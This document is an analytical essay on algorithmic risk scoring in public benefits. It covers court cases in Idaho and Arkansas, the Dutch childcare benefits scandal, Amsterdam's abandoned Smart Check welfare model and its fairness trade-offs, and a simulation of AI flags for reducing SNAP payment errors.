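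A federal appeals court kept the cuts on hold in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) because a notice has to give the reasons for a reduction. The following year, the trial judge held that the formula used to set people's budgets was too unreliable to satisfy due process. He also criticised the appeals process because people had no written standards to argue from. The second ruling matters more for an agency that hopes to solve its problems with clearer notices, because a clear explanation of an unreliable formula would still have left people with the wrong budget.

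In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state gave that decision to software, which sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and allotted hours to each group. Nurses still visited and filled in the form, but they could no longer change the hours, even for someone who plainly needed more. Some people lost many hours a week. Lawsuits revealed mistakes in how the software handled conditions such as cerebral palsy.

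The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order against the new method in *Ledgerwood* (2017) because the state's public notice of its new rules hadn't mentioned it. The Idaho courts required reasons for each person's cut, while the Arkansas court required the state to tell the public about the method before adopting it. A disabled person needs both, because without public notice nobody can object until the cuts begin, and a general notice doesn't tell anyone why their own hours fell from 50 to 30.

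### Scores that claimants didn't know about

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency gave more than 350,000 students a risk score when it checked for misuse of grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the agency's model contributed to indirect discrimination, even though it was a short set of rules. Students could not have discovered this discrimination from explanations of their own scores. The original audit found it by using national statistics office figures on students' countries of birth and origin.

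In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people claiming help with childcare costs. Over six years, nearly 35,000 parents were falsely accused of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

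An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International found in 2021 that the official got no information about why a score was high. It also found that nationality was one of the inputs. A reviewer who doesn't know why a file is suspicious can't check the reason, so he can only search for something wrong, and he will often find it in a childcare claim with a year of invoices.

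The algorithm caused only part of the harm. Officials and courts applied the law so strictly that a small mistake could cost a family its whole allowance. Under a milder rule, the same biased selection would still have led to unfair inspections, but it would have ruined far fewer families.

Rotterdam used a similar approach for people already on welfare. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the training data, the model and the code. The city scored people on factors such as their mental health history, relationships and languages. It investigated hundreds of them a year because of their scores, which few of them knew existed.

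Poland's profiling system sorted jobseekers into groups that determined what help they could get. An official was involved in every case, but the advisers who could change a person's group rarely did. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the data used for profiling had to be set out in a statute rather than a minister's regulation.

Austria planned a similar system but never used it on live cases. According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), its employment service briefly piloted a model that rated jobseekers' chances as high, medium or low, then put it on hold because of legal objections. Attributes such as gender and nationality could lower a person's rating. *Information That Matters* (2024) adds that the service planned to improve the model using cases in which staff disagreed with it. Critics warned that staff had too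 little training in overruling it. If Austrian advisers had disagreed as rarely as Polish ones, the model would have received very few corrections, and the service might have taken the lack of disagreement as a sign that the model was accurate.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019, the year the childcare benefits algorithm became public. The model was meant to identify welfare applications that deserved investigation, which caseworkers did by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and an investigation may delay payment. More than half of the city's investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share justified, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

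It took most of the precautions that experts recommend:

- **Readable model.** Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model. It used 15 features, including assets, earlier claims and the number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age.
- **Outside advice.** The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.
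- **Consultation.** The city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. It then dropped some features, but the council still asked it to stop.
- **Human review.** One employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided the claim, according to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in a public register. The city also wrote work instructions to discourage automation bias, and trained staff to use the model's information.

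The first of those three employees had the most important job. The other two could prevent a wrongful refusal, but only after the applicant had been through an investigation, which was the harm the city most wanted to reduce. The register entry doesn't include how often the first employee rejected a flag.

The city built the model from about 3,400 past investigations and tested it on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version:

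| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged | 26% | 44% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the measure in the second row and non-Dutch applicants worse on the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be investigated needlessly. On the fourth, an honest non-Dutch applicant was 70% more likely to be flagged than an honest Dutch one. The city's choice was defensible, but it understated the disparity that honest non-Dutch applicants faced.

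When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, no realistic model can be equal on all these measures. The city reduced the gap by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities, and it did the reverse among applicants who hadn't deserved it. The model then wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants almost equally often. But the gap between parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to fix, grew.

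The live pilot in mid-2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely than theirs to be justified. The bias had also changed direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than foreigners. In November 2023 the city stopped the project, which had cost about €500,000 plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

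### Why it failed

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the mix of cases in the training data led to the extra investigations. More than half of those cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. A model trained on such data tends to score ordinary people too high, so the cut-off of 0.56 flagged too many of them. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. But the mix of cases wouldn't explain why the bias reversed.

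Chance might explain part of the reversal. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The 2.2-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted roughly another 12 months of testing. At the same pace, that would have brought the total to about 8,000 applications and cut the margin of error to 1.4 points, which is small enough to tell whether a gap of that size was real. It would also have exposed thousands more applicants to a model that might be discriminating against them.

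Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought more testing would not address the underlying problem. Balancing the results for migrants as a whole can leave migrant women worse off, and balancing the results for migrant women can leave those in one district worse off. Each smaller group also has fewer cases to test. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can establish discrimination only after it has happened. She would address its causes rather than adjust a model afterwards. The worsening result for parents supports their views, though it doesn't prove that every such model must fail.

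The Participation Council objected to Smart Check's whole purpose, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, 48 of 1,600 applications would be fraudulent. If a model caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, it would produce 38 correct flags and 155 wrong ones. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so more of its flags would have been useful than in this example, but the council was right that most accusations are false when fraud is rare.

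Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers who had their own bias. The city's tests had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Stopping the model didn't help those applicants, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

The cut-off seems the best explanation for the number of flags, but there is no settled explanation for the bias. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center, however, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. A city that repeats the experiment should compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications, and should set the cut-off using ordinary applications.

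Amsterdam decided beforehand what would count as success and stopped when the model fell short. The readable model and published data let outsiders confirm the problems but didn't make the model fair. The register entry still says Smart Check is better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

### AI checks on food benefits

A 2025 law gives American states a strong financial reason to check benefit payments. From October 2027, they must pay part of the cost of SNAP, the federal food benefit, if errors reach 6% of the money they pay out. Many states already use risk models to choose which cases to check again before payment.

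*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, from November 2026, simulates adding AI flags that point a reviewer to specific discrepancies. On the study's estimates, 27 jurisdictions start at or above the limit. The number that would get below it depends on how often reviewers correct a real error once the AI has flagged it:

| Real flagged errors that reviewers correct | Below 6% with AI flags alone | Below 6% with flags, risk scores and ordinary reviews |
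|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 of 27 | 24 of 27 |
| 80% (main case) | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 100% | 21 of 27 | 27 of 27 |

All three rates are assumptions. The simulation also assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors that a file could reveal. In the main case, the AI and the reviewer together correct 64% of those errors (0.8 × 0.8), and at the lowest rate they correct 48%. In this design, an error that the reviewer misses stays uncorrected because nobody searches a flagged case again.

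Even a 60% catch rate may be optimistic for some errors. In the experiment with emissions figures, people caught only 31% of the numbers that broke a definition. They had no AI flag pointing to the problem. A flag should help, but a state can't assume that its staff will catch misapplied rules at twice that rate. It would have to plant such errors and count how many the staff catch.

The AI also can't flag income that leaves no trace in the file, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. Flags alone would bring all 27 jurisdictions below the limit if the AI could detect those errors too, but only 14 if it could detect only mistakes in data entry, calculation and policy. Which errors the AI can detect therefore matters more than whether reviewers correct 60% or 100% of its flags.

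The 6% limit counts overpayments and underpayments to households that receive the benefit. A household that a state wrongly refuses isn't in the sample, so the refusal doesn't raise the error rate. A reviewer who asks for one more document may prevent an overpayment, or may keep an eligible family from getting benefits because it can't find the document in time. States that pilot these tools should count wrongful refusals and delays along with payment errors.
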